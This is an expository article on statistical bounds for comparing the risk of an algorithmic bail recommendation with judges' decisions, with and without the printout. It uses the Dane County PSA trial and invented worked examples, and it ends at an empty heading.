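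The longer trial confirmed that the printout influenced decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58 per cent when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, at 30 per cent with the printout and 19 per cent without. But new criminal activity did not differ significantly, occurring in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without. Danser and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

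Commissioner Hanson had believed that the printout improved his decisions. In December 2019, Greiner and colleagues asked him how he would react if it had no effect on such outcomes, and he answered, "I'd be astonished." By then, the county had decided to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody starting in January 2020, four years before it had the final results.

Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the lack of effect. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, since those with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than those with low scores. If so, following the recommendation more closely would not have improved the judge's accuracy much. The other is that bail barely deters anyone.

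The second explanation affects how to read the final report alongside the interim analysis, because the two measure different things. The final report compares how many people in each arm got into trouble, whatever the judge had ordered. The score W measures whether the judge chose the right people for cash bail. If bail deters nobody, the same number of people will be arrested again in both arms, however well the judge chooses. Dane County Community Justice Council's *A Renewed Vision for the Future* reports that the study found no harmful effects from using the PSA. That is true of the outcomes in the final report, but rates of new arrests could be equal even if the printout led the judge to demand cash bail from more people who did not need it.

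## How does the pattern of agreement bound the difference between AI and human?

The comparison of the judge with and without the printout is exact because the unknown number of harmless cases cancels. An AI-alone system has no arm of its own, so part of its comparison with the judge stays unknown. That part is limited because the system would treat most people as the judge did. In the invented human-alone arm, the judge and the algorithm choose the same order in 710 of 1,000 cases. The difference in risk comes entirely from the other 290, and the records show how 200 of those turned out, which leaves 90 in doubt.

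### Where the losses cancel

For any one person, the loss under each system depends on the decision and on the baseline outcome. The table lists every combination.

| AI recommendation and human decision | Baseline outcome | Human's loss | AI's loss | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | Bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both release | Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both restrict | Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
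| Both restrict | Harmless | ℓ | ℓ | 0 |
| AI restricts, human releases | Bad | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AI restricts, human releases | Harmless | 0 | ℓ | +ℓ |
| AI releases, human restricts | Bad | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AI releases, human restricts | Harmless | ℓ | 0 | −ℓ |

The first four rows do not affect the difference between AI and human. This matters most for the 160 people whom both would restrict, because nobody knows how many of them needed restricting. Each needless restriction counts equally against both systems.

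Let a be the share of all cases that are observed disagreements with a bad outcome, and b the share that are observed disagreements with a harmless one. In both, the human released someone the AI would have restricted, so the outcome is on record. Let c be the share of unobserved disagreements, in which the human restricted someone the AI would have released. Finally, let u be the part of c that would have ended badly on a signature bond. Adding up the last four rows of the table gives

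R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(0)) = ℓb − a + u − ℓ(c − u)

The data give a, b and c. They do not give u, but u is a part of c, so it lies between 0 and c. Putting in these two extremes gives the bounds from one arm:

ℓb − a − ℓc ≤ R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(0)) ≤ ℓb − a + c

The interval has a width of (1 + ℓ)c. The factor is 1 + ℓ because each hidden outcome affects both systems. If one of the restricted people turns out to be bad rather than harmless, the human has one fewer false positive and the AI has one more false negative.

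In the invented human-alone arm, a is 0.05, b is 0.15 and c is 0.09. With ℓ = 1, the AI-alone risk is therefore between 1 and 19 percentage points higher than the human-alone risk, so the algorithm does worse than the judge whatever the hidden outcomes are. The difference is 1 point if none of the 90 people in the unobserved disagreements would have been arrested again, in which case the judge restricted them all needlessly. It is 19 points if all 90 would have been arrested again, in which case the judge was right each time.

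The same reasoning bounds each kind of error. The AI-alone false negative proportion minus the human-alone one is u − a, which is between −5 and +4 points. For the false positive proportion, the difference is b − c + u, which is between 6 and 15 points. Both differences are lowest when u is 0 and highest when u is 0.09, so with ℓ = 1 the lower ends of the two intervals add up to the 1 point for risk, and the upper ends add up to the 19 points.

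These bounds don't require a randomised trial. A court could calculate them from old files alone if it could work out the algorithm's recommendation for each case and if the recorded outcome of each released person was the baseline outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat such records as a special case of their framework in which every case went to the same arm, and note that the bounds then tend to be wider.

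### An older idea

Filling in missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values is a much older method than algorithmic bail. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1989) considered how to estimate an average when some outcomes are missing and may differ from the rest. Economists had mostly assumed a model of the selection. Manski pointed out that the average has bounds if the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value, a restriction that the article describes as not studied before. In the invented human-alone arm, 150 people had bad outcomes and the outcomes of 250 are hidden, so between 15 and 40 per cent of all arrestees would get into trouble on a signature bond.

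Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the use of bounds to the 1920s and 1930s, when Gini and Frisch bounded the slope of a regression line whose variables contain measurement error. In Molinari's account, a systematic programme began in 1989. The researcher first works out what the data imply with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the interval. The aim is to show readers how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, though the analysis may also end in a single number.

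Worst-case bounds have a reputation for being too wide to use, and they deserve it in their best-known application, estimating an average treatment effect. Suppose researchers want the average effect of cash bail on new arrests. Each person has two possible outcomes, one under cash bail and one under a signature bond, and the records show only one of them. Because half of the outcomes are always missing, the bounds for a yes-or-no outcome are always exactly 100 percentage points apart and can never exclude zero. Bounds on the difference between AI and human can be narrower because the comparison uses only the outcome under a signature bond, and needs it only for people whom the two systems would treat differently.

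### Why subtracting separate bounds does worse

Bounding each system's risk separately and then subtracting is a more obvious approach, but it gives an interval 50 points wide, compared with 18 for the direct bounds, and leaves open which system is better. In the human-alone arm, the judge released 550 of the 640 people the AI would have released, and 100 of these releases went badly. The outcomes for the other 90 are unknown, so the AI-alone system would have between 100 and 190 false negatives. It would also have between 150 and 310 false positives. With ℓ = 1, its risk is between 25 and 50 per cent, while the human-alone risk is between 15 and 40 per cent. The AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is therefore between 25 − 40 = −15 and 50 − 15 = +35 points.

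Both calculations use the same data and assumptions, but the separate calculation treats the 160 people whom both systems would restrict inconsistently. Its lower end of −15 combines the AI's lowest possible risk, which requires all 160 to be people who would have got into trouble, with the human's highest possible risk, which requires the same 160 to be harmless. The upper end of +35 requires the reverse, so no group of arrestees could produce either figure.

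The 90 unobserved disagreements add no excess width, because the AI's risk is lowest and the human's risk is highest under the same condition, which is that all 90 are harmless. The excess width therefore comes entirely from cases where the two systems agree. It is 2 × 16 = 32 points, the difference between 50 and 18.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. They consider decisions such as ordering a medical test, where a positive decision reveals the outcome instead of hiding it. The redundant uncertainty is then in the patients whom neither policy would test. They showed that, for accuracy, bounding the difference directly rather than subtracting separate bounds shortens the interval by at least twice the uncertainty in that group. For some other measures, such as the share of tested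 patients who turn out to be ill, subtracting separate bounds gives an interval just as short, because patients whom neither policy tests don't affect the measure.

Guerdan and colleagues designed their method for institutions that have not yet adopted an algorithm and have only records of past decisions. A randomised trial like Dane County's also provides data from a second arm.

### What the second arm adds

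The hidden quantity u refers to people whom the judge restricted in the human-alone arm. Everyone the AI would release is a more useful group to consider, because it is the same in both arms. Let q be the share of all cases in which the AI recommends release and the baseline outcome is bad, which is the AI-alone system's false negative proportion. Randomisation makes q equal in the two arms, apart from chance, and the data from each arm give separate bounds on it.

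| People the AI would release, per 1,000 cases | Human-alone arm | Human-with-AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Human released, bad outcome | 100 | 125 |
| Human released, harmless outcome | 450 | 435 |
| Human restricted, outcome hidden | 90 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes possible in the whole group of 640 | 100 to 190 | 125 to 205 |

The true number must fit both ranges, so it lies between 125 and 190. The lower limit comes from the human-with-AI arm, where the judge released more people who got into trouble. The upper limit comes from the human-alone arm, where 450 of the 640 are known to be harmless.

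The earlier comparison of the two arms showed that at least 25 of the 90 people in the unobserved disagreements must be bad cases. This rules out the end of the one-arm interval that was most favorable to the algorithm. With ℓ = 1, the difference between AI-alone and human-alone now lies between 6 and 19 points.

The comparison with the human-with-AI system uses the other arm's agreement table, where a is 0.04, b is 0.15 and c is 0.08. That arm alone would therefore give an interval of 3 to 19 points. Since q cannot exceed 0.19, at most 65 of the 80 hidden outcomes can be bad, which narrows the interval to 3 to 16 points.

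Both intervals are 13 points wide, and one is shifted 3 points from the other because, with ℓ = 1, the first difference equals 2q − 0.19 and the second equals 2q − 0.22. The gap of 0.03 is the exact difference between the judge with and without the printout. The three comparisons therefore involve only one unknown. If we knew the AI's false negative proportion, for example from a small extra study, both intervals would become single numbers.

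### Theorem 3

The general result is Theorem 3 of Ben-Michael and colleagues. It allows for X, the recorded characteristics of each case, such as age and criminal history:

E[L₀(X)] ≤ R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(0)) ≤ E[U₀(X)]

E[L₁(X)] ≤ R(ℓ; A) − R(ℓ; D(1)) ≤ E[U₁(X)]

The first line compares AI-alone with human-alone, and the second compares AI-alone with human-with-AI. E is the average over all cases. The formulas for the two bounds use six shares, each calculated only among cases with given characteristics x. The variable z is the arm of the human system being compared, with 0 for the arm without the printout and 1 for the arm with it.

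| Symbol | Share of cases in which | Invented data, z = 0, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| r | the AI recommends release | 640 |
| m | AI and human both release and the outcome is bad, in whichever arm this share is larger | 125 |
| h | AI and human both release and the outcome is harmless, in whichever arm this share is larger | 450 |
| f_z | the human in arm z releases and the outcome is bad | 150 |
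| s_z | the human in arm z releases and the AI would restrict | 200 |
| c_z | the human in arm z restricts and the AI would release | 90 |

The lower and upper bounds are then

L_z(x) = (1 + ℓ) × (m − f_z) + ℓ × (s_z − c_z)

U_z(x) = (1 + ℓ) × (r − f_z − h) + ℓ × (s_z − c_z)

The value of q lies between m and r − h, where m and h are the two maxima over the arms. The last bracket is the same in both formulas and compares the numbers of people whom each system would restrict but the other would release.

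For the invented data, with ℓ = 1 and counts per 1,000, L₀ = 2 × (125 − 150) + (200 − 90) = 60 and U₀ = 2 × (640 − 150 − 450) + (200 − 90) = 190. These are the 6 and 19 points found above.

Subtracting one bound from the other gives the width:

E[U_z(X) − L_z(X)] = (1 + ℓ) × E[r − m − h]

In the example, the width is 2 × (640 − 125 − 450) = 130 per 1,000, or 13 points. The formula does not depend on the arm z, so both comparisons have intervals of the same width. It involves only people the AI would release. How often the human releases people the AI would restrict shifts the whole interval up or down without changing its width. With only one arm, the expression reduces to (1 + ℓ)c. Adding the second arm can never widen the interval, because a maximum over two arms is at least as large as the value in either.

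The theorem needs the same assumptions as the exact comparison, namely single-blinding and either randomisation or an equivalent assumption in an observational study. It does not assume that the judge's reasons are in the data.

### What the recorded characteristics contribute

The formulas take each maximum within groups of similar cases and only then average, which can shorten the interval further. Suppose that 300 of the 640 people whom the AI would release are under 30, and that the earlier counts divide like this:

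| Age | Human-alone arm: released, bad / harmless | Human-with-AI arm: released, bad / harmless | Possible bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 (300 people) | 70 / 180 | 100 / 180 | 100 to 120 |
| 30 or over (340 people) | 30 / 270 | 25 / 255 | 30 to 70 |
| Both groups (640 people) | 100 / 450 | 125 / 435 | 130 to 190 |

Using the ages raises the lower limit from 125 to 130, because the human-with-AI arm gives the better limit for younger people and the human-alone arm gives the better one for older people. This narrows the range for the difference between AI-alone and human-alone from 6 to 19 points to 7 to 19. The gain is small here, and there would be none if the same arm gave the better limit in every age group.

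Shortening the range this way requires only that the trial also assigned cases at random within each age group, and adds no assumption about behaviour. However, smaller groups make each limit harder to estimate, so Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the choice of characteristics to the researcher.

### Why no shorter interval is possible

To prove that bounds are sharp, it is enough to describe a population that fits everything on record and reaches each end. For the invented data, without the split by age, two such populations look like this:

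| Among the 640 people the AI would release | Population at the lower end | Population at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Bad baseline outcomes | 125 | 190 |
| Human-alone arm: restricted, bad / harmless | 25 / 65 | 90 / 0 |
| Human-with-AI arm: restricted, bad / harmless | 0 / 80 | 65 / 15 |
| AI-alone risk minus human-alone risk | 6 points | 19 points |
| AI-alone risk minus human-with-AI risk | 3 points | 16 points |

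Each population reproduces the trial's records exactly. In the first, the human-alone arm contains 100 released and 25 restricted people with bad outcomes, and the human-with-AI arm contains 125 released and none restricted. Both arms therefore have 125 people with bad outcomes, as randomisation requires, and both have 515 harmless people. In the second population, each arm has 190 people with bad outcomes and 450 harmless people.

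To complete the construction, we must assign baseline outcomes to the 360 people whom the AI would restrict. Any number of bad outcomes from 50 to 210 fits the records, and the choice doesn't affect the risk difference. We also assign each person the decision they would have received in the other arm. No record shows both decisions for the same person, so any pairing that reproduces the counts works.

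The two populations produce identical data, so no analysis of those data can tell them apart, however many cases it has. Every difference from 6 to 19 points is possible, because q can take any value between its limits. A shorter interval therefore requires an added assumption or further information, such as the ages above.

Ben-Michael and colleagues checked the range of the hidden quantity a second way, using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. The eight unknowns are the numbers of restricted people with bad and with harmless baseline outcomes, for each recommendation in each arm. The constraints split into two separate problems, one for people the AI would release and one for people it would restrict, each with four unknowns and three equations.

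Among the people the AI would release in the invented data, 90 are restricted in the human-alone arm and 80 in the human-with-AI arm, and the first group must contain 25 more bad cases than the second. The four unknowns are the numbers of bad and harmless cases in each group. The extreme solutions occur where one of these numbers is zero, so there are only four candidates. If the human-with-AI group has no bad cases, the result is the lower-end population in the table. If the human-alone group has no harmless cases, the result is the upper-end population. The other two candidates are impossible because they would need −15 harmless people or −25 bad ones. The algebra for the general case gives the same limits as the proof.

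Subtracting the bounds on each system's own risk can give an unnecessarily wide interval for the difference, even when those bounds are sharp. With both arms, the human-alone risk is between 15 and 37.5 per cent, as found earlier, and the supplement's formulas put the AI-alone risk between 27.5 and 50 per cent. Both intervals are as short as possible. Subtracting the human-alone risk from the AI-alone risk gives an interval from −10 to +35 points, which is still far wider than 6 to 19 because it pairs extremes that the two risks cannot reach in the same population.

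### Estimating the ends from a limited number of cases

A trial has to estimate both bounds, and the maxima make this harder. If two arms have the same true share of bad releases, chance will make one look higher, and the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too large. Taking the larger estimated share therefore gives a lower bound that is too high on average. The same bias makes the upper bound too low, so the estimated interval is too short.

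Ben-Michael and colleagues first use statistical models to predict which arm gives the better limit for each kind of case, then estimate the limit from that arm. In their bail analysis they use cross-fitting, in which the models used for each case are fitted to other parts of the data. Picking the wrong arm still gives a valid limit, but one that is looser than necessary, which tends to widen the interval. This is the safer direction for an error, because a conclusion that holds with the looser limit would also hold with the tighter one. The method works best when the arms differ clearly. When they are close, the right arm is hard to pick, but picking the wrong one loosens the limit only slightly.

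The 95 per cent confidence interval extends the estimated bounds by 1.645 standard errors at each end instead of the usual 1.96, because the true difference cannot be close to both ends of a long interval at once. If each end in the invented example had a standard error of 2 points, the interval of 6 to 19 would become roughly 3 to 22. More cases would shrink only the 6 or 7 points added in total. When the bounds are very close together, an interval built with the smaller multiplier can miss the true difference on either side, so its real coverage can fall to about 90 per cent.

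### When the bounds cross

The two arms may also contradict each other. Suppose the human-with-AI arm had recorded 200 bad outcomes, instead of 125, among the 560 people whom both the judge and the AI released. At least 200 of the 640 people the AI released would then have bad outcomes. But in the human-alone arm, 450 of the AI's 640 releases had no bad outcome, so at most 190 could have one. With ℓ = 1, the formulas would give a lower bound of 21 points and an upper bound of 19.

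No population can produce such data if the assumptions are true, so either at least one assumption is false or the crossing arose by chance in a small sample. Ben-Michael and colleagues give two possible causes. The arms may contain different kinds of people, as they would if a clerk had steered riskier people towards even case numbers. Or the printout may affect outcomes by some route other than the bail decision.

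Researchers can run this check separately for people the AI would release and people it would restrict. In each group, bad releases in the human-with-AI arm can exceed those in the human-alone arm by at most the number of people the judge restricted in the human-alone arm. They can be fewer by at most the number the judge restricted in the human-with-AI arm. The same limits apply to harmless releases. In the invented data, among people the AI would release, the difference in bad releases is +25, which is within the permitted range of −80 to +90, so there is no contradiction.

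Bounds from a single arm cannot cross, because their width is (1 + ℓ)c and c cannot be negative. This illustrates Molinari's general point that intervals that are valid but not sharp may be enough to answer the question, but they leave out some of the information in the data, so they are less able to expose a false assumption.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. Suppose closer supervision in the human-with-AI arm revealed 20 new offences per 1,000 cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If these all involved people whom both judge and algorithm released, that arm would record 145 bad outcomes in this group instead of 125. The interval for AI-alone minus human-alone would become 10 to 19 points instead of 6 to 19. If the true difference were 7 points, the interval would miss it, but the test would still pass because the bounds would not cross. They would cross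 only if supervision added more than 65 recorded offences per 1,000.

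## When are the bounds informative?

A county learns roughly how much the choice of system matters if the interval for the risk difference is narrow, and which system has the lower risk if the interval excludes zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the bounds tend to be narrow when the judge's decisions match the recommendations. But a judge and an algorithm that nearly always agree can't differ much in risk, so even a narrow interval may include zero.

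Suppose an algorithm disagrees with the judge in only 20 of 1,000 cases. The judge released 10 of these people, five of whom were arrested again, and restricted the other 10. With ℓ = 1, the AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is between −1 and +1 percentage points, so either could be better. A county could still use this result to choose between them on cost or legal grounds, knowing that their risks differ by at most one point. Now suppose another algorithm disagrees with the judge in 400 of the 1,000 cases. The judge released 300 of these people, of whom 50 were arrested again, and restricted the other 100. The difference is now between 10 and 30 points. This interval is ten times as long, but it lies entirely above zero, so the judge does better.

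As before, a is the share of all cases that are observed disagreements with a bad outcome, b is the share that are observed disagreements with a harmless outcome, and c is the share that are unobserved disagreements. Dividing all three by ten also divides both ends of the one-arm interval by ten, so their signs don't change. The signs therefore depend on the proportions of the three kinds of disagreement rather than on how many disagreements there are.

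The number of disagreements does affect how many cases a study needs. The invented human-alone arm, where the lower bound is 1 point with ℓ = 1, would need about 18,000 cases for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the bound is above zero. If disagreements were a tenth as common but in the same mix, it would need about 180,000.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses the same criterion for choosing between classifiers when only some test cases have labels. The choice is settled if the same classifier would win whatever the missing labels are. The researcher can then stop collecting labels, even if each classifier's score is still uncertain.

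### Conditions from one arm

With a single arm, the AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is at least ℓb − a − ℓc and at most ℓb − a + c. The data show that the human is better when the lower bound is above zero, which means

ℓ(b − c) > a

If b ≤ c, the left side cannot be positive, so no loss ratio is high enough. The bounds can therefore show that the human is better only if b > c and ℓ > a/(b − c).

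The data show that the AI is better when the upper bound is below zero, which means

ℓb < a − c

This requires a > c and ℓ < (a − c)/b.

In the invented human-alone arm, a is 0.05, b is 0.15 and c is 0.09. The bounds show that the judge is better if ℓ is above 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. They cannot show that the algorithm is better at any loss ratio, because a is smaller than c.

Both verdicts require a + b > c, meaning that observed disagreements must outnumber unobserved ones. A researcher can check this condition from the arm's agreement table before collecting any outcomes. If it doesn't hold, outcomes from that arm cannot support either verdict, however many cases there are. Even when it holds, the interval may still include zero, depending on how the outcomes split.

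The agreement table also shows how lopsided the outcomes would have to be. Let k be the number of unobserved disagreements divided by the number of observed ones, and let p be the share of observed disagreements that end badly. Dividing the two conditions by a + b gives

human shown better if p < ℓ(1 − k)/(1 + ℓ)

AI shown better if p > (ℓ + k)/(1 + ℓ)

The gap between these two thresholds is exactly k, whatever the loss ratio.

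| Unobserved disagreements per observed one (k) | ℓ = 0.5: human better below / AI better above | ℓ = 1: human better below / AI better above | ℓ = 2: human better below / AI better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% / 50% | 37.5% / 62.5% | 50% / 75% |
| 0.5 | 17% / 67% | 25% / 75% | 33% / 83% |
| 0.75 | 8% / 83% | 12.5% / 87.5% | 17% / 92% |

These thresholds make it easier to show that the human is better when bad outcomes are fairly uncommon. In the invented human-alone arm, k is 0.45, and 20 per cent of the people the judge released had a bad outcome. Among the released people whom the algorithm would have restricted, the share is 25 per cent. With ℓ = 1, the algorithm could be shown to be better only if more than 72.5 per cent of this group had a bad outcome. Lowering ℓ reduces this threshold, but never below 45 per cent. An algorithm could be considerably better than the judge without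 reaching the threshold, so failure to show that it is better is only weak evidence against it.

### The direction of disagreement

Two algorithms can agree with the same judge equally often and still differ greatly in how much we can learn about them from the data. Suppose the judge releases 750 of 1,000 people and restricts the other 250, and each algorithm agrees with the judge in 800 cases. When the strict algorithm disagrees, it usually restricts someone the judge released, while the lenient one usually releases someone the judge restricted. For each algorithm, a quarter of the disagreements with observed outcomes end badly.

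| Per 1,000 cases | Strict algorithm | Lenient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the judge | 800 | 800 |
| Observed disagreements, bad / harmless | 40 / 120 | 10 / 30 |
| Unobserved disagreements | 40 | 160 |
| AI-alone risk minus human-alone risk, ℓ = 1 | 4 to 12 points | −14 to +18 points |
| Judge shown to be better | if ℓ > 0.5 | never |
| Algorithm shown to be better | never | never |

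Different outcomes could not have made the comparison conclusive for the lenient algorithm, because 160 outcomes would still be unobserved whether all 40 of its observed disagreements had ended badly or none had. For the strict algorithm, a different split of good and bad outcomes could have produced a conclusive result in its favour.

If the algorithm restricts everyone the judge restricts and some others as well, c is zero and the interval becomes a single number, ℓb − a, even though the algorithm never decided alone. If the algorithm instead releases everyone the judge releases and some others as well, a and b are zero, and the interval runs from −ℓc to c, which always includes zero.

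This is a problem for a county that is considering an algorithm because it hopes to detain fewer people. The records can show that a harsh algorithm is too harsh, but they usually cannot show that a lenient one is safe. Ben-Michael and colleagues had this problem with sentencing records from Pennsylvania, where the algorithm was more lenient than the judges and every interval included zero.

In other fields, how informative the bounds are depends on which decision hides the outcome. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants, so it can evaluate an algorithm that would refuse some of its borrowers much more easily than one that would lend to people it turned away. A hospital that learns whether patients are ill only by testing them can evaluate an algorithm that would order fewer tests. An algorithm meant to find patients whom physicians overlook is much harder to evaluate, because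 nobody tested those patients.

Guerdan and colleagues, who study decisions of this second kind, write that intervals tend to be uninformative without further causal assumptions. That warning is reasonable for algorithms that extend loans or tests to new people, but too pessimistic for algorithms that mainly withhold what human decision-makers have been granting.

### The loss ratio and the two kinds of error

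Part of the comparison doesn't depend on ℓ. With one arm, the AI-alone false positive proportion minus the human-alone one is between b − c and b, and the same difference for false negatives is between −a and c − a. A single arm can therefore show that the AI makes more false positives, if b > c, or fewer false negatives, if a > c. It can never show that the AI makes fewer false positives or more false negatives, because b cannot be negative and −a cannot be positive.

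In the invented human-alone arm, the bounds determine the sign of only the difference in false positives. Even without agreeing on a loss ratio, a county learns that the algorithm would needlessly require cash bail from at least 60 more people per 1,000 than judges deciding alone would.

How much each of these findings matters depends on the loss ratio ℓ. When ℓ is very high, the risk difference depends almost entirely on false positives, so whether there is a verdict depends on how b compares with c. When ℓ is close to zero, the risk difference depends mostly on false negatives, and a and c matter instead.

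The bounds can show that an algorithm makes fewer errors of one kind than the judge and more of the other. Suppose the strict algorithm had been better at finding risky people, so that 100 of its 160 observed disagreements ended badly and 60 were harmless, with 40 unobserved disagreements as before. It would then make 6 to 10 points fewer false negatives than the judge and 2 to 6 points more false positives. The bounds would establish that the algorithm is better if ℓ is below 1 and that the judge is better if ℓ is above 5. Between 1 and 5, the answer would depend on the 40 unobserved outcomes.

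A county that knows its loss ratio, ℓ, only roughly can check whether the data favour the same decision-maker across its whole plausible range. For many values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100, Ben-Michael and colleagues test whether the lower bound is above zero and whether the upper bound is below zero, using a 5 per cent significance level. They then report at which loss ratios the data favour the human, favour the AI or leave the preference ambiguous.

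The ambiguous range comes from both hidden outcomes and sampling error, and more cases reduce only the sampling error. With unlimited cases in the invented human-alone arm, the judge is better above a loss ratio of 0.83. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the judge would be significantly better only above about 1.5. A larger sample would move this threshold back towards 0.83 but never below it.

### What a second arm adds

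Adding a second arm can show which decision-maker is better when one arm can't. With both invented arms, the lower bound on the AI-alone risk minus the human-alone risk is 85ℓ − 25 per 1,000 cases, compared with 60ℓ − 50 from only the human-alone arm. The two-arm bound is positive whenever ℓ is above 0.29, which shows that the judge is better. For a county with ℓ = 0.5, the interval is −2 to 11.5 points from one arm and 1.75 to 11.5 points from both.

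The gain comes from the judge treating people differently in the two arms. If the judge ignored the printout, both arms would have the same shares of bad and harmless releases, and the second would only enlarge the sample. If the judge followed every recommendation to release, the human-with-AI arm would show the baseline outcomes of everyone the algorithm would release. That would give the AI-alone system's false negative proportion and allow an exact comparison of its risk with that of either human system.

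Most trials will fall between these extremes. The interval from two arms is at most (1 + ℓ) times the smaller of their shares of unobserved disagreements. In the invented data, those shares are 9 and 8 per cent, so with ℓ = 1 the interval can be at most 16 points long, and it is actually 13.

An arm in which the judge trusts the algorithm too much can therefore help evaluate the algorithm. Each time the judge releases a risky person on a bad recommendation, the human-with-AI system makes a mistake, but the outcome also shows how the AI-alone system would have done.

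### What recorded characteristics add

Dividing the cases into groups, for example by age, does nothing to shorten the overall interval from one arm. The formulas only add, subtract and multiply by ℓ, so the totals are the same whether a researcher calculates them group by group or all at once. Suppose the invented human-alone arm divides by age as follows:

| Age | a, per 1,000 cases | b, per 1,000 cases | c, per 1,000 cases | Contribution to the interval, ℓ = 1 |
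|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30 | 60 | 50 | −20 to +80 |
| 30 or over | 20 | 90 | 40 | +30 to +110 |
| Everyone | 50 | 150 | 90 | +10 to +190 |

The last row is the sum of the two above it, and is the same interval of 1 to 19 points as before. Splitting by age shows that the judge is better for people aged 30 or over whatever the hidden outcomes are, but that either could be better for younger people.

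The statistical literature on treatment effects contains the same result. *Adding covariates to bounds* (Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which averaging a bound over groups gives the same bound as ignoring the groups.

With two randomised arms, using the characteristics can shorten the interval, as the earlier split by age showed. It can never lengthen the interval, because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

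Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2023), in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, proved a result of this kind for trials in which some people don't follow their assigned treatment. Random assignment in these trials serves the same role as the printout, since it changes what treatment people receive and affects their outcomes only in that way. They showed that using characteristics recorded before the trial can never lengthen the interval for the average treatment effect. In their invented example, using two such characteristics turns an interval that includes zero into a short one that excludes it. They call the example somewhat extreme because they would not usually expect the interval to become so short.

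In the bail example, the gain from age is more modest. Splitting by age raised the minimum number of bad outcomes among the people whom the algorithm would release from 125 to 130 per 1,000 cases. This lowers the loss ratio above which each human system is shown to be better than the AI-alone system:

| Data used | Human-alone shown better if ℓ is above | Human-with-AI shown better if ℓ is above |
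|---|---|---|
| That system's own arm | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Both arms | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Both arms, split by age | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The second arm does not change the threshold for the human-with-AI system, because that system's own arm already gives the better lower limit. Splitting people by age changes the threshold, because the human-alone arm gives a better limit for those aged 30 or over.

The most useful characteristics are therefore the ones that predict how the printout changes the judge's decisions. A characteristic that predicts new arrests but is unrelated to which arm gives the better limit makes the estimates more precise but does not shorten the interval between the limits.

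Very small groups increase the bias that comes from taking the larger of two noisy shares. If the true share of bad releases is 20 per cent in each arm and a group has 10 cases per arm, the larger of the two observed shares will average about 27 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that estimation may become harder as researchers add characteristics.

Assumptions about the characteristics can also affect how informative the bounds are. If researchers assume that a characteristic affects the outcome only through the decision, as might be true of which judge is on duty, it works like a set of additional study arms. Jonzon and colleagues show that averaging over such a characteristic gives bounds that are valid but may no longer be sharp.

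### A rule that releases everyone

The simplest algorithm recommends a signature bond for everyone. It needs no data about the arrestee, and some people would favour it because they doubt that cash bail deters anything. It is also the most lenient algorithm, so it has no observed disagreements with the judge. In the invented human-alone arm, c is the full 25 per cent of people whom the judge restricted. With ℓ = 1, the interval runs from −25 to +25 points, and it would include zero at any other loss ratio too.

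Two arms can give more informative bounds than one because each provides information about the people restricted in the other. At least 25 of the 250 people restricted in the human-alone arm would have had a bad outcome on a signature bond. Releasing all 250 would therefore add at least 25 false negatives and remove at most 225 false positives. The human-alone system is better than releasing everyone if ℓ is below 25/225, or about 0.11.

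In the human-with-AI arm, at least 15 of the 250 restricted people were harmless, so releasing all 250 would remove at least 15 false positives and add at most 235 false negatives. Releasing everyone is therefore better than the human-with-AI system if ℓ is above 235/15, or about 15.7.

Few counties would choose a loss ratio as low as 0.11 or as high as 15.7, so although the second arm can settle the question in principle, it is of little practical help here. A printout that changed more decisions could bring these thresholds closer to 1. Characteristics, including the recommendation itself, also affect how informative the bounds are. The figure of 25 comes from comparing the arms separately for people whom the original algorithm would release and those whom it would restrict, and comparing the whole arms would have given only 15.

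### Planning a study

Someone planning a study can work out much of this before it begins:

- **Fill in the agreement table first.** This takes only past decisions and the algorithm's recommendation for each case. If the human restricted people against the recommendation at least as often as they released people against it, outcomes from that arm alone cannot settle the overall comparison.
- **Agree on a range of loss ratios before seeing outcomes.** Then compare the thresholds for p with a realistic guess at how many observed disagreements will end badly. If the guess falls well inside the gap, plan for a second arm or a different design.
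- **Test whether the recommendation changes decisions.** In a short pilot, look at the people whom the algorithm would release. If the human treats them the same with and without the recommendation, a second arm will do little to shorten the interval.
- **Choose a few characteristics in advance.** Prefer those that are likely to predict how the human responds to the recommendation.
- **Set the sample size by the distance from zero.** In the invented human-alone arm, an 80 per cent chance of a verdict takes about 18,000 cases with ℓ = 1, where the lower bound is 1 point. With ℓ = 2, the bound is 7 points and about 1,300 cases are enough. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide an open-source package for the statistical language R, called aihuman, for applying their methods.
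- **Spend more on the harder comparison.** *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a design for work that a human or an AI agent can repeat alone, with more repetitions for whichever comparison needs more evidence. In its clinical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but not better than the model alone, so a study planned around the first comparison could have led to the wrong choice. Bail decisions cannot be repeated like this, but a county can still base its sample size on the comparison with the AI-alone system.

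## What have the bounds shown on real data?

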